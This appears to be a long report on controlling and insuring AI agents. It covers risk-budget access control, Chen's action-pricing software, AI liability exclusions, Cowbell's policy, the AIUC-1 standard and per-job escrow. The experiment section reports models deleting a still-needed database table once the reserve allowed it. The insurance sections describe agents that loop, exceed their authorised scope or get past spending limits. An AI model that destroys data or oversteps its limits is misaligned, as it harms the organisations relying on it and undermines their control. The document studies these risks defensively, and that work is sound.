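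People also widen permissions to avoid interruptions. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let certain commands run without a permission request. Many of these rules let the agent run any program written in a language such as Python. Such a rule is broader than it looks, because a Python program can delete files or send data just as a direct command can.

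An agent's permission has to match what its credential can do. A refund agent should have a credential that works only for refunds, up to the cap and for a short time, and the payment service should enforce those limits itself. The organisation should keep broader credentials out of any file the agent can read. Otherwise, the loss calculation has to include everything those credentials can reach.

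### Access control by risk budget

The idea of granting access up to a loss limit is older than AI agents. In December 2004, JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, proposed it for military secrets in its report *Horizontal Integration*. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), JASON reasoned that the country should first decide how many secret and top-secret documents it can tolerate losing each year. The number has to be above zero, because every operation carries some risk. The country should then share information more widely until the risk is "increased to its tolerable maximum (but no higher)".

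JASON noticed that strict rules were leading people to work outside the system. Images from Predator drones in Iraq, for example, were officially unclassified, and the military protected them with improvised procedures. Claude Code has had a similar problem. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

JASON also wanted to judge the risk of each transaction rather than give every document a fixed label. The Washington Times (2004) reported that JASON considered it less risky to show someone a document once on a secure screen than to give them a paper copy. JASON's unit of risk was a token for one day's on-screen access to one document by an average person with Secret clearance. But it didn't explain how to calculate the number of tokens needed for other kinds of access.

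Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, supplied a calculation. They worked at IBM and the US Department of Defense, and they defined the risk of letting a person read something as its value multiplied by the probability that the person would disclose it. To estimate the probability, they began with an index of temptation:

Temptation = a^(o − s) ÷ (m − o)

In this formula, o is the sensitivity of the information, s is the person's clearance and m is a sensitivity level too high for a machine to decide on. The constant a sets how quickly temptation grows. If a is 10 and m is 6, a person who reads level-4 information has a temptation of 0.5 with level-4 clearance and 5 with level-3 clearance. A second formula turns this temptation index into a probability, and a separate estimate covers accidental disclosure by people who have little need for the information.

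The system compares the resulting risk with two boundaries. It allows any access below the lower one and refuses any access above the upper one. In between, it grants access but deducts the amount above the lower boundary from the user's personal line of risk credit. If the boundaries are 10 and 100, an access with a risk of 40 uses 30 units, so a user with 200 units can make six such accesses. The organisation can cap the risk from these exceptions by limiting the total credit it issues.

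Cheng and colleagues wanted managers to compare the risk each person had taken with the results, and to give more credit to those who had used it well. They also proposed a market in which users could buy and sell units of risk. Neither incentive means much to an AI agent, but both could work for the departments that run agents. A sales department that wanted its agent to do more could buy part of the support department's risk allowance.

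Cheng and colleagues admit that the probabilities in this system are guesses. They argue that every access rule rests on a guess about what people will do, and that it is better to state the guess as a number and correct it over time.

### A price for every action

*Insuring Every Action* (Hao-Hsuan Chen, 2026) applies a risk budget to agents. Chen's software prices each action before it can be carried out, whereas Xu and colleagues estimate the risk of a whole task from its log. The agent can only propose actions, and the software assigns each proposal to one of seven classes. Each class has a safe default that takes effect if the budget is too small for the proposed action.

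| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Viewing an order | The action itself |
| Adding data | Saving an internal note | The action itself |
| Small payment | A coupon within the cap | The action itself |
| Changing data | Updating an address | Show the change without making it |
| Destroying data | Deleting a table | Log the proposal |
| Large payment | A refund above the cap | Draft it for a person to approve |
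| Outside commitment | Emailing a customer | Pass it to a person and pause |

Fixed rules classify each action by what it does, not by the tool's name. An action that both pays money and commits an outsider counts as an outside commitment, because Chen considers that property the hardest to insure. The cap that separates small payments from large ones doesn't depend on the available budget, so a large budget can't cause a large refund to be classed as small.

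Actions in the first three classes go ahead free of charge. For other actions, the price is the estimated extra loss from taking the action instead of its safe default, plus a margin for errors in the estimate. If the reserve, a budget the organisation has set aside, covers the price, the software deducts the price and issues a token for that one action. Otherwise, the agent gets the safe default.

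The token solves the credential problem because the agent never holds a key to the database or the payment service. A separate program carries out the action when it receives a valid token. The token expires, and it becomes invalid early if the relevant data change after the software sets the price. The software deducts from the reserve in a single step, so two agents that share a budget can't both spend the same remaining money.

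Suppose an agent proposes a $500 refund and the cap is $50. The refund is a large payment, and its safe default is a draft for somebody to approve. Chen's pricing rule for refunds multiplies the amount above $50 by 1.5, so the price is 675. A reserve of 500 is too small to cover this, so the agent can only leave a draft. With a reserve of 1,000, the refund goes through and 325 remains. The rule adds up a customer's refunds over a rolling period, so a second $500 refund to the same customer in that period would be priced at another 750. That is more than the remaining 325, so the agent would have to draft it.

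The price of deleting a table was about 6,359. With a reserve of 500, the software logs the proposal and does not delete the table. With a reserve of 6,500, it deletes the table, which leaves only about 141 for anything else. Chen notes that an organisation could choose a stricter safe default, such as making an offline backup as well as logging the proposal.

Chen also derives a guarantee for the whole budget. Suppose an agent takes 100 priced actions and the organisation wants to be 95% sure that total losses won't exceed the total of the prices. It can allow each price a 0.05% chance of being too low, because the chance that any of them is too low is then at most 5%. The guarantee holds only if each price is high enough 99.95% of the time, which nobody can check without a great deal of loss data.

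These cautious prices use up the budget quickly. At an error rate of 0.4%, a $500 refund has an expected loss of $2, but it takes 675 out of the reserve. The software doesn't put this amount back when the refund turns out to be correct, so the organisation has to decide when to refill the reserve. It could return the price of each refund once an error would normally have been found, which would make the reserve work like the limit over a rolling window.

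Chen keeps a separate reserve for each area of business, which for refunds can mean one per customer. This stops an agent from getting around the limit by splitting a refund into smaller ones, but it doesn't cap the total refunded across customers. With a reserve of 1,000 for each of 500 customers, the agent could pay out 500,000. An organisation would need another limit across all customers to stay within its ceiling.

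### How much authority each reserve releases

Chen tested the method in four settings and measured the authority the software released, which is the share of side effects it allowed the agent to carry out. Larger and more serious actions counted for more in some settings.

| Setting | Authority released at each reserve | Reserve needed for half |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated refunds | 20% at 100, 40% at 200, 63% at 400, 77% at 700, all at 1,000 | 289 |
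| Recorded retail tasks | 26% at 250, 45% at 500, 88% at 1,000, all at 1,500 | 576 |
| Recorded airline tasks | 4% at 500, 50% at 1,000, 79% at 2,500 | 1,014 |
| Database tasks | None up to 5,500, 55% at 8,000 | 6,457 |

The reserve needed to release half of the authority was 22 times as large for the database as for refunds. One passage in Chen's paper gives the database figure as above 8,000, but 55% of the authority was already released at that level. Chen attributes the differences between settings to how hard it is to undo their most serious actions, since refunds are capped and a deleted table is gone unless there is a backup. That is plausible, but the prices come from losses that Chen assumed. The database would have needed a smaller reserve if Chen had assumed that the deleted table was worth less.

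In the refund setting, agents gained authority gradually as the reserve grew. Raising the reserve from 400 to 700 increased the average loss from $52 to $147. The change was more abrupt in the database setting. At a reserve of 6,250, no agent could destroy anything, and the average loss was $227. At 6,500, agents destroyed data in 53% of the runs, and the average loss was $947. A manager who made this 4% increase would probably not realise that it quadrupled the loss.

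Chen then gave three models (OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, and DeepSeek-V3.1) live access to a real database through the software. One task involved a table that looked unused but was still needed. In the other, the agent had to clean up rows marked as out of date. Each model attempted each task five times at every budget.

In all 30 runs with a reserve of 500, the software prevented the whole loss, which Chen had estimated at $1,350 for the table and $700 for the rows. This result was nearly certain in advance because the harmful actions had prices far above 500.

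The software would allow the deletion in the runs with a reserve of 6,500. Both OpenAI models deleted the table in all five runs, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two. The loss therefore depended on the model even though the permissions were identical, which is a good reason to reset an agent's permissions after changing its model.

The models also differed in how many further priced actions they proposed after the first refusal, with averages between 1.0 and 2.4. GPT-5.4-mini proposed the most in the table task and the fewest in the other. When the software passed refused deletions to a person, each run of the table task produced between 1.8 and 3.0 requests on average. A tight budget can therefore create the stream of approval requests that makes reviewers careless.

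This was a pilot with three models, two tasks and five runs of each. The refund setting was a simulation with five scenarios. The retail and airline settings each replayed 30 old recordings, which can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal. The assumed losses are a bigger limitation than the small samples. The guarantee treats prices and losses as the same unit, but the table's price was nearly five times the loss Chen assigned to deleting it. A company that used these prices would make its agents very cautious without knowing whether it needed that much caution.

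The method also leaves out disclosure. It treats reading as free, and the software keeps a separate budget for reading, but Chen doesn't say how to price privacy. Cheng and colleagues' earlier system, which prices only reading, is a better starting point for an agent with access to confidential records.

Chen writes that no budget can price reversing an obligation to a third party, yet in the airline setting the agent could make bookings once the reserve reached 750. An organisation that accepts Chen's argument should refer such commitments to a person whatever the size of the reserve, or at least refer those without a known cancellation fee.

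### Fixed rules or prices

Chen compared priced permissions with a fixed cap on each action in the refund simulation. The cap released 75% of the authority with an average loss of $287, only slightly less than the $302 with no controls. Priced permissions with a reserve of 700 released 77% with an average loss of $147. The losses included the cost of refusing legitimate requests, so the software couldn't achieve a low loss just by blocking everything. But Chen tried only one cap, on five scenarios with invented losses, and a better cap might have removed much of the difference.

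Fixed rules have advantages that this comparison doesn't measure. An employee can read them, an auditor can test them and a payment service can enforce them instantly. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* points out that estimating risk may take too long in a large system, and that a malicious user may do damage before mitigation takes effect. An agent making ordinary mistakes could also do damage in that time if the price was too low.

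Prices also make permissions depend on the order of events. An agent that has spent most of its reserve on unimportant changes in the morning can't make an urgent one in the afternoon. A fixed rule allows or forbids the urgent change regardless of what the agent did earlier, although adding a cumulative limit brings back some of the dependence on order.

Fixed rules are better where actions differ mainly in amount, where nobody has good estimates of the losses, or where a harm is unacceptable at any price. As an example of the last case, Claude Code's automated check is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to run the command themselves or leave the automatic mode.

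Prices work better than fixed rules where an agent takes many kinds of action that draw on the same ceiling. With fixed rules, the organisation would have to divide the ceiling in advance between refunds, database changes and orders, and part of it would usually go unused. A shared reserve lets the agent use the whole amount for whatever the day's work requires. It can also replace some of the informal exceptions that JASON found, because the organisation can see what each exception costs.

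Prices and fixed limits can work together. In Cheng and colleagues' system, prices apply only between a level that is always allowed and one that is always refused. For the invented shop's refund agent, a review threshold and a rolling total are probably enough. An assistant that handles email, orders and databases would benefit more from prices, but its losses are much harder to estimate. The shop should therefore start it with a small reserve and strict fixed limits.

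## What AI liability policies cover, exclude and cost

According to Trout and colleagues, most of insurers' exposure to AI losses is in cyber, professional and general liability policies that neither name those losses nor exclude them. Whether this "silent coverage" pays for an agent's mistake depends on how well the mistake fits terms that insurers wrote for hackers, negligent professionals and accidents.

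### A wrong payment under the older policies

Suppose a wholesaler lets its agent pay invoices of up to $100,000 without approval. The agent confuses two suppliers with similar names and sends $80,000 to the wrong one, which goes into liquidation before returning the money. The wholesaler still owes the right supplier, so it pays $80,000 twice.

The wholesaler's cyber policy probably won't help. Most such policies are built around a specific security event, such as an employee's unauthorised access or an attack on a server, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The wholesaler's agent used access the company had deliberately given it. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurer Armilla, told Reuters that the harder cases have no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials.

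The insurer QBE's cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. That would help if the agent had exposed the payment system to a thief. But if an agent works as designed and makes a costly decision, some insurers may treat that decision as a non-cyber event.

Professional cover has a different gap. A technology errors and omissions policy covers negligent mistakes in a company's products or services, as the law firm Fenwick explains in *The End of 'Silent AI'?* The wholesaler was paying its own bill rather than providing a service, so its loss falls outside that cover. If a bookkeeping firm's agent made the same payment for a client, the client could claim for bad service and the firm's policy might cover the claim.

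General liability insurance covers claims for bodily injury and property damage (Coverage A) and for "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation (Coverage B), and the $80,000 loss is none of these. A crime policy usually requires theft or fraud, and nobody stole the money. Directors' and officers' insurance might pay to defend them if shareholders alleged that they had failed to supervise the agent, but it wouldn't replace the $80,000.

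Fenwick points out that cover usually depends on the type of legal claim rather than the technology involved. One faulty hiring tool could lead to an employment claim, a privacy claim and a shareholder suit, each under a different policy. As insurers narrow each policy separately, a company can hold four or five policies without any of them covering the whole loss.

### What the exclusions remove

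The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms on which most US general liability insurers base their policies. In January 2026, ISO introduced optional endorsements (pages that change a policy's terms) that exclude generative AI. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the Big "I", the US association of independent insurance agents, describes three of them.

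| Form | Policy it changes | Losses excluded if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability, Coverages A and B | Bodily injury, property damage, personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability, Coverage B only | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

CG 40 48, in the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, including text and code. An agent built on a language model fits this definition even if the harm comes from its actions rather than its writing. Trout and colleagues consider the definition workable for an exclusion but object that it groups agents with much simpler systems. Speakers at an event reported in Big "I"'s *Discover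 the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* noted that the definitions don't separate a company's internal AI tools from services it buys.

These forms wouldn't change the wholesaler's position, since general liability insurance wouldn't have covered the wrong payment anyway. They would matter if an agent ordered the wrong replacement part and the repaired machine injured its operator.

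W.R. Berkley, a US insurer, has gone much further with an exclusion it calls "absolute". The exclusion is for policies covering directors and officers, errors and omissions, and the people who manage pension and benefit plans. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, from a legal blog for insurance buyers, sets out its scope. It removes claims that stem from:

- the development, use or deployment of AI, whether proven or only alleged;
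- what a company states or discloses about AI;
- alleged breaches of laws on AI;
- demands or legal duties to look into, monitor or deal with AI risks.

Berkley's exclusion defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, which, read literally, includes a spam filter. The exclusion also applies to use "by any person or entity", so the AI need not belong to the insured company. It would affect the bookkeeping firm, because the client's claim arises directly from the use of an agent. Hamilton, another insurer, excludes only generative AI but extends the exclusion to claims "in any way involving" its use.

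Big "I"'s *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* lists crime cover among the types of policy that are starting to include sweeping AI exclusions. A company might expect its crime policy to cover the loss if its agent pays a fraudster's fake invoice, so it should check the policy for such an exclusion.

Evidence of the uptake of generative AI exclusions comes mostly from filings with state regulators. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of these exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. Rosanes traces the exclusions to six ISO forms, so the count may include more than the three forms Big "I" describes.

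The number of AI exclusions filed with regulators doesn't show how many policies contain one. An insurer that files one form in 40 states creates 40 records, and it may then attach the form to every policy it sells or to hardly any. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers have all sought approval for exclusions, and regulators granted more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites The Information. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), has also seen insurers file more requests to use the ISO forms. Insurers have clearly obtained permission to exclude AI on a large scale, but it is still unknown how many businesses now hold a policy with an exclusion. A company has to read its own endorsements to find out whether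 it does.

### The dispute over exclusions

Insurers have good reason to be cautious. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line. A human inspector might miss one faulty unit, but the AI system could pass the entire defective run and cause thousands of identical claims. Insurers have little loss history for pricing this risk, and under silent coverage they carry it without having charged for it.

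Trout and colleagues accept exclusions as a correction, since exclusions give insurers and policyholders more certainty about what the policy covers. But an insurer that excludes AI losses gains no experience with them that would help it offer cover later.

In October 2026, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, objected that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). He said there had been very few claims so far and wanted a more detailed discussion of how AI changes each risk. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, argued that where AI only develops an existing risk, nobody will be able to separate AI from the other causes of a loss.

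Studer's argument is convincing, although Marsh arranges insurance for businesses and so has an interest in keeping their cover broad. If a technician follows an AI summary of a machine's maintenance manual and the machine later injures someone, the cause may be the summary, the technician's work or a worn part. Under a broad exclusion, the company and its insurer could spend years arguing over which it was.

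Policyholder Pulse argues that even an "absolute" AI exclusion shouldn't block every claim involving AI, though it says it is uncertain how courts will apply these exclusions. US courts generally read exclusions narrowly and against the insurer. If any part of a lawsuit might be covered, the insurer usually has to defend the whole suit. Courts have also refused to let an exclusion remove nearly everything a policy promised, which could help a company that uses AI throughout its business. These arguments may succeed in court, but not soon enough for a company that needs $300,000 this month.

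The think tank CSIS, in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, predicts that widespread exclusions would "undoubtedly" slow AI adoption in the United States. That is plausible for a hospital or a bank, but "undoubtedly" is too strong. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI, but the reason they gave was concern about errors and malfunctions.

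Cyber insurers have mostly avoided new exclusions. Claims Journal found that they were instead clarifying how existing terms apply to AI, and Beazley, a British insurer, said it was developing new cover as new risks emerged. A clarification confirming that a mistaken payment isn't a security event could be as unhelpful to the wholesaler as an exclusion.

### Policies written for AI

Affirmative coverage states which AI losses the insurer will pay. Some insurers add it to an existing policy by endorsement, often with a sub-limit, which is a lower limit for one type of loss. Others sell it as a separate policy.

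| Product | Buyer | Trigger | Losses covered | Limit and retention | Price | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | Not found | AI risks such as underperformance, false outputs and infringement | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Armilla | Not found | As for aiSure | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| AXA XL | Not found | As for aiSure | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
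| AIUC | Companies that sell or use agents | An agent causes harm | Third-party; first-party not found | Not found | Depends on how safe the system is | Not found |
| Testudo (as planned in 2025) | Companies using AI from vendors | Claims over AI errors, infringement, defamation, injury, damage or disclosure | Third-party | Not found | Not found | Not found; declines AI developers and vendors |
| Cowbell | Small and medium-sized US businesses using agents | An "AI Incident" | First-party and third-party | Not found | Depends partly on three AI factors | Not found |

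The entries for aiSure, Armilla and AXA XL are based on Claims Journal's joint description, so any one product may not cover every risk listed. The entry for AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is based on Fortune (2025). "Not found" doesn't mean that a policy lacks the term, since insurers often disclose limits, retentions and prices only in a quotation.

Trout and colleagues put the highest limits for standalone AI policies at $50 million. They estimate that the largest companies will need 10 to 100 times as much cover, and describe current products as expensive, in short supply and often narrow. The limits might be enough for a smaller company. The firm that feared a $3m loss of data needs far less than $50 million, so the exclusions and the price matter more to it.

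Cowbell also sells Prime One, a cyber policy that covers AI-related incidents. It has limits of up to $10 million and is meant for organisations with annual revenue between $250 million and $1 billion. Cowbell's AI liability policy is a separate product and may have quite a different limit.

The type of loss a policy covers matters as much as its limit. Testudo's planned policy would cover a customer's financial loss from a negligent AI error, so it might have helped an airline whose chatbot misdescribed its fares. It wouldn't help the wholesaler, which has lost its own money and faces no claim.

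Without published prices, a buyer can compare quotations for different retentions. Suppose an insurer would charge $6,000 a year less for a policy with a $100,000 retention than for one with a $25,000 retention. The lower retention then costs 8% of the extra $75,000 it covers. On average, it pays for itself only if the company expects to lose that $75,000 more often than about once in 12 years. The company might still want it if it couldn't easily find another $75,000.

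A large organisation can also set up a captive, an insurance company it owns. Fenwick suggests that a captive could pay when an AI exclusion blocks a claim under another policy. A captive can help the organisation set money aside and divide losses between departments, but the organisation still bears the loss unless the captive buys insurance of its own.

### Cowbell's "AI Incident"

Cowbell designed its AI liability policy for agents that act without a person in the decision. It goes on sale on 1 January 2027, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Instead of a security event, the policy requires an "AI Incident", in which an AI tool:

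- goes beyond the scope the company authorised;
- takes an action without the approval it needed;
- reveals data it had no authority to share;
- gives an inaccurate or unsafe output;
- doesn't stay within the controls set for it.

An AI Incident can also involve deliberate manipulation by an outsider, unstable behaviour, discrimination by an algorithm, or model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions change. The policy therefore groups some attacks with mistakes.

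The policy may cover the company's own costs of investigating an incident, isolating the AI tool, preserving evidence, correcting or withdrawing a wrong output, and notifying the people who received it. A separate part, called Direct Transaction Loss, covers money the company can't recover after manipulation, an unapproved action or a failure of controls.

The Runaway Cost part covers unauthorised usage charges from an agent that loops, keeps expanding its task or gets past a spending limit that the company failed to enforce. For example, it covers a weekend of failed retries that the customer would otherwise have to pay the AI provider for. Another part covers charges that outsiders run up using stolen credentials.

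*Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a scenario from Cowbell similar to the wholesaler's. An accounts-payable agent misreads approval statuses and releases duplicate payments and payments for cancelled orders without a person's approval. A supplier then goes into liquidation, so the company can't recover all the money.

The wholesaler's case differs from Cowbell's scenario, in which the agent lacked the approval it needed. The wholesaler had allowed its agent to pay up to $100,000 without approval, and the agent stayed within its scope. Choosing the wrong supplier could count as an inaccurate output, which would make it an AI Incident. But Direct Transaction Loss requires manipulation, an unapproved action or a control failure, and the wholesaler might struggle to show any of them.

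If the wholesaler had required approval above $50,000 and the agent had broken the rule, the $80,000 would fit the description much better. A company that gives its agent wide authority could therefore have less cover for the agent's ordinary mistakes. The final policy wording may resolve this. A buyer should ask Cowbell in writing before relying on the cover.

The liability cover may pay for a company's defence, settlements and damages. Insurance Journal lists claims for discrimination, copyright or trademark infringement, bodily injury and property damage. The list doesn't include purely financial harm to customers, but it may be incomplete. In one of Cowbell's scenarios, clients sue a bookkeeping firm after its agent files their tax returns at outdated rates. Where the law permits, the policy may also cover some fines, compensation to consumers and punitive damages.

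Cowbell will sell the policy through wholesale brokers on a non-admitted basis. A non-admitted insurer isn't licensed in the buyer's state in the usual way. It has more freedom over its wording and prices, but its customers generally aren't protected by the state fund that pays claims when a licensed insurer fails. Rosanes notes that no admitted product replaces the cover that the generative AI exclusions remove. A small company buying a specialist policy should therefore check the insurer's finances as well as the policy's terms.

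### What underwriters ask

Cowbell assesses three AI-specific factors: observability, autonomy and governance. Bacudo explains them as how a business monitors its AI tools, what authority the tools have and which controls govern their use. Cowbell says businesses that use tools such as Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT can see these factors through its software connectors.

For the wholesaler, the questions about autonomy would be what the agent can pay, up to what amount, and when it needs approval. A good answer would give the limits the payment service enforces and list any other systems the agent can access with its credentials.

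Logs matter both when the company buys the policy and when it makes a claim. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from faults in the underlying model, because one fault could affect many customers at once. Yet they acknowledge that without proper logs it is often impossible to tell whether a loss came from the model's hallucination or from how the company set up its agent. If the wholesaler's log records only the payment, neither the wholesaler nor the insurer can show why the agent chose the wrong supplier.

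Trout and colleagues want underwriters to test agents as well as ask about safeguards. They compare such testing to measuring a car's braking distance instead of asking whether it has brakes. For the wholesaler's agent, the tests should include invoices from suppliers with similar names. Trout and colleagues also recommend chaos testing where suitable, in which testers deliberately break part of a system to see how the rest responds.

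Insurers differ on how much auditing they require. Audits are central to AIUC's business, while Testudo promised before its launch to avoid invasive and time-consuming ones. A quick application appeals to small buyers, but an insurer that doesn't test companies has less reason to offer careful ones lower premiums.

Underwriters' existing checks may be too lax. In surveys cited by Trout and colleagues, nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market considered their customers' AI risk management adequate, but only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, so the gap suggests, but doesn't prove, that underwriters are overconfident.

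A company should answer an insurer's questions carefully. Policyholder Pulse warns that statements about AI controls may come under scrutiny in a later dispute. If the wholesaler states that a person approves every payment above $50,000, it needs to check that no employee has switched the approvals off.

### The AIUC-1 standard

AIUC-1 is a set of security, safety and reliability requirements for companies that build or use AI agents. AIUC released it in 2025 and revises it every quarter. To earn a certificate, a company must pass an audit and its agent must reach set scores in standardised tests. These tests are also repeated every quarter.

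AIUC-1 prescribes specific technical safeguards against hallucinations, such as filters that check whether an answer is based on a source and citations that users can see. Outside testers then measure the results. The US government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework mentions hallucinations and recommends safeguards. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI (from a different ISO, the International Organization for Standardization), doesn't mention them. It requires a company to define and document how it verifies its systems but gives no further guidance.

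Trout and colleagues compare four standards and consider AIUC-1 the only one that sets minimum test scores. They also describe it as rigid and burdensome, and say it keeps changing. AIUC-1 contains no controls for the company that supplies the underlying model, so a certificate doesn't show that this company is reliable.

Three of this comparison's authors, including Trout, have an interest in the result because they work for AIUC, which writes the standard and sells the insurance. The authors disclose this and say they judged every standard on the same points, using only its published text.

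AIUC's two roles could work well together, because an insurer that pays for agents' mistakes has a reason to write requirements that prevent them. US property insurers founded the testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories for a similar purpose in 1894. But AIUC also benefits if more companies adopt its standard, which could tempt it to make certificates easier to obtain or to require controls that mainly suit its own business. Fortune describes the audits as independent, which should reduce that risk. The best way to judge the standard would be to compare claims from certified and uncertified companies, but there are too few claims to do this.

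A certificate is also unlikely to settle a negligence case by itself. US courts often apply the Hand formula, under which a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the loss it was expected to prevent. An organisation makes much the same comparison when it decides which payments to review. Trout and colleagues expect the records from an audit to help a company defend itself even if the court gives the certificate little weight.

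### Escrow and collateral for each job

An insurance policy usually covers a year of an agent's work. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes arranging protection for each job separately. Its Agentic Risk Standard, published in April 2026, sets rules for paying an agent's provider and for compensating the user if the job fails.

If a user risks only the fee, as with a report or a slide deck, the standard uses escrow. A third party holds the fee and releases it to the provider once an evaluator confirms that the work meets the agreement. Otherwise, the user gets the fee back.

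Holding the provider's fee in escrow isn't enough protection if the agent also needs the user's money to do the job. In one example, a user wants an agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars, and the provider's $2 fee goes into escrow. An underwriter asks the user for a $0.20 premium and the provider for $1 of collateral, which the provider can lose if the job fails. If the user declines the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, a person can still approve the job but then bears the whole risk.

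When an AI assistant acts for the user, the assistant and either the user or the underwriter must approve the release of the money. The underwriter may therefore approve a payment that no person has reviewed, but it has its own money at stake.

In the simulation that accompanies the proposal, the premium is:

Premium = p × (M − D) × (1 + λ)

M is the money at risk, D the collateral, p the underwriter's estimate of the probability of failure and λ the loading. If a job puts $1,000 at risk, has a 10% chance of failing and requires $300 of collateral, the premium is $70 without a loading and $105 with a loading of 50%. If the job fails, the user receives $300 from the provider's collateral and $700 from the underwriter.

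Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs, assuming an average failure probability of 15%. Without a loading, users bought cover for 44.6% of jobs, and their average loss was 61% lower than in a market with no underwriter. With a loading of 100%, they bought cover for 12.6% of jobs, and their average loss was 24% lower.

The underwriter ended $1,412 in debt without a loading and $3,419 ahead with a 10% loading. Hua and colleagues conclude that an underwriter needs a loading to survive. I agree, because a loading gives it a margin against bad luck, but this single result is weak evidence. The underwriter in this test knew every job's true failure probability, so premiums without a loading would match its payouts on average, and whether it finished slightly ahead or behind depended on luck.

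The 61% figure also overstates how well users did, because their losses don't include the premiums they paid. Without a loading, the underwriter on average returns the premiums to users as compensation. As a group, users gain mainly from the collateral that providers forfeit and from risky jobs that don't go ahead. Failed jobs fell by 12% to 23%, depending on the loading, because some providers refused to post collateral and some of those jobs were cancelled.

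Poor risk estimates did much more damage than a low loading. When the underwriter missed every risk, it charged nothing, users took cover for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter finished $67,483 in debt. An underwriter that far in debt couldn't in practice pay users what they were owed under the contract.

The standard suits a company that hires an agent from an outside provider. The wholesaler runs its own agent, so nobody else would post collateral, although an underwriter could still insure each payment. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that privacy harm has no agreed monetary value, so an underwriter would struggle to set the collateral or compensation for a disclosure. The method is easier to apply to an $80,000 payment because both sides know in advance how much money is at risk.

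## What insurers' terms say about tolerable loss

An insurer that covers agents' mistakes risks its money on an estimate of how often they will happen and how much they will cost. A company with little loss history might try to infer that estimate from the policy's terms. If an insurer will cover wrong payments for $4,000 a year but won't cover lost data at any price, the company could conclude that it can tolerate wrong payments but not lost data.

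That conclusion rests on a chain of reasoning:

- insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk;
- they know something about the risk from agents;
- competition keeps premiums close to the expected loss plus a loading;
- so their terms show which losses somebody can price.

Even if all of this holds, a loss that an insurer can price may still be more than a particular company can afford.

### What insurers have at stake and what they know

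Most of insurers' exposure to agents didn't come from a decision about agents. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of it was in silent coverage as of March 2026. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers were still silent on AI in September. So although insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, a company whose cyber policy doesn't mention agents can't infer that its insurer studied them and found the risk acceptable.

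Where a policy does name AI, the firm that designed the policy may not be the one that pays claims. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 threats involving AI, and found that managing general agents dominate the market for AI cover. These firms design and sell policies, usually for a commission, and the insurers behind them pay the claims. A managing general agent that prices badly may lose its backers, but those insurers bear the losses first.

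Insurers also have little experience to draw on. Leung and colleagues found no published claims record for any AI policy. At the time of their study, Armilla and AIUC had been selling AI policies for less than two policy years. Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018 but doesn't publish its losses for that product.

A companion study compared the 55 threats with 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026. It found little relation between how often a threat occurred and how many products covered it. Seven products covered model drift, which had no recorded incidents, while three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. A model that slowly gets worse rarely makes the news, so the incident count for drift is probably too low. Still, the mismatch suggests insurers choose what to cover partly by what they can measure.

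Insurers can price a risk well even without a record of claims. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives the example of nuclear power insurers, who by the 1970s expected about one serious incident in 400 reactor-years. That turned out to be the right order of magnitude, unlike a government report's estimate of one in 20,000. But those insurers could send engineers to inspect a small number of plants that changed slowly. An insurer of agents may have thousands of customers, any of whom can change the model or its permissions in an afternoon.

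### What else affects a premium

Competition can push premiums towards the expected loss, but it can also push them below it. In June 2026, Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* described a softening market for liability insurance, in which insurers were reluctant to exclude AI. A policy without an exclusion may therefore reflect the insurer's wish to keep customers rather than a low risk. Specialist AI policies are still in short supply, which can push their premiums above the expected loss.

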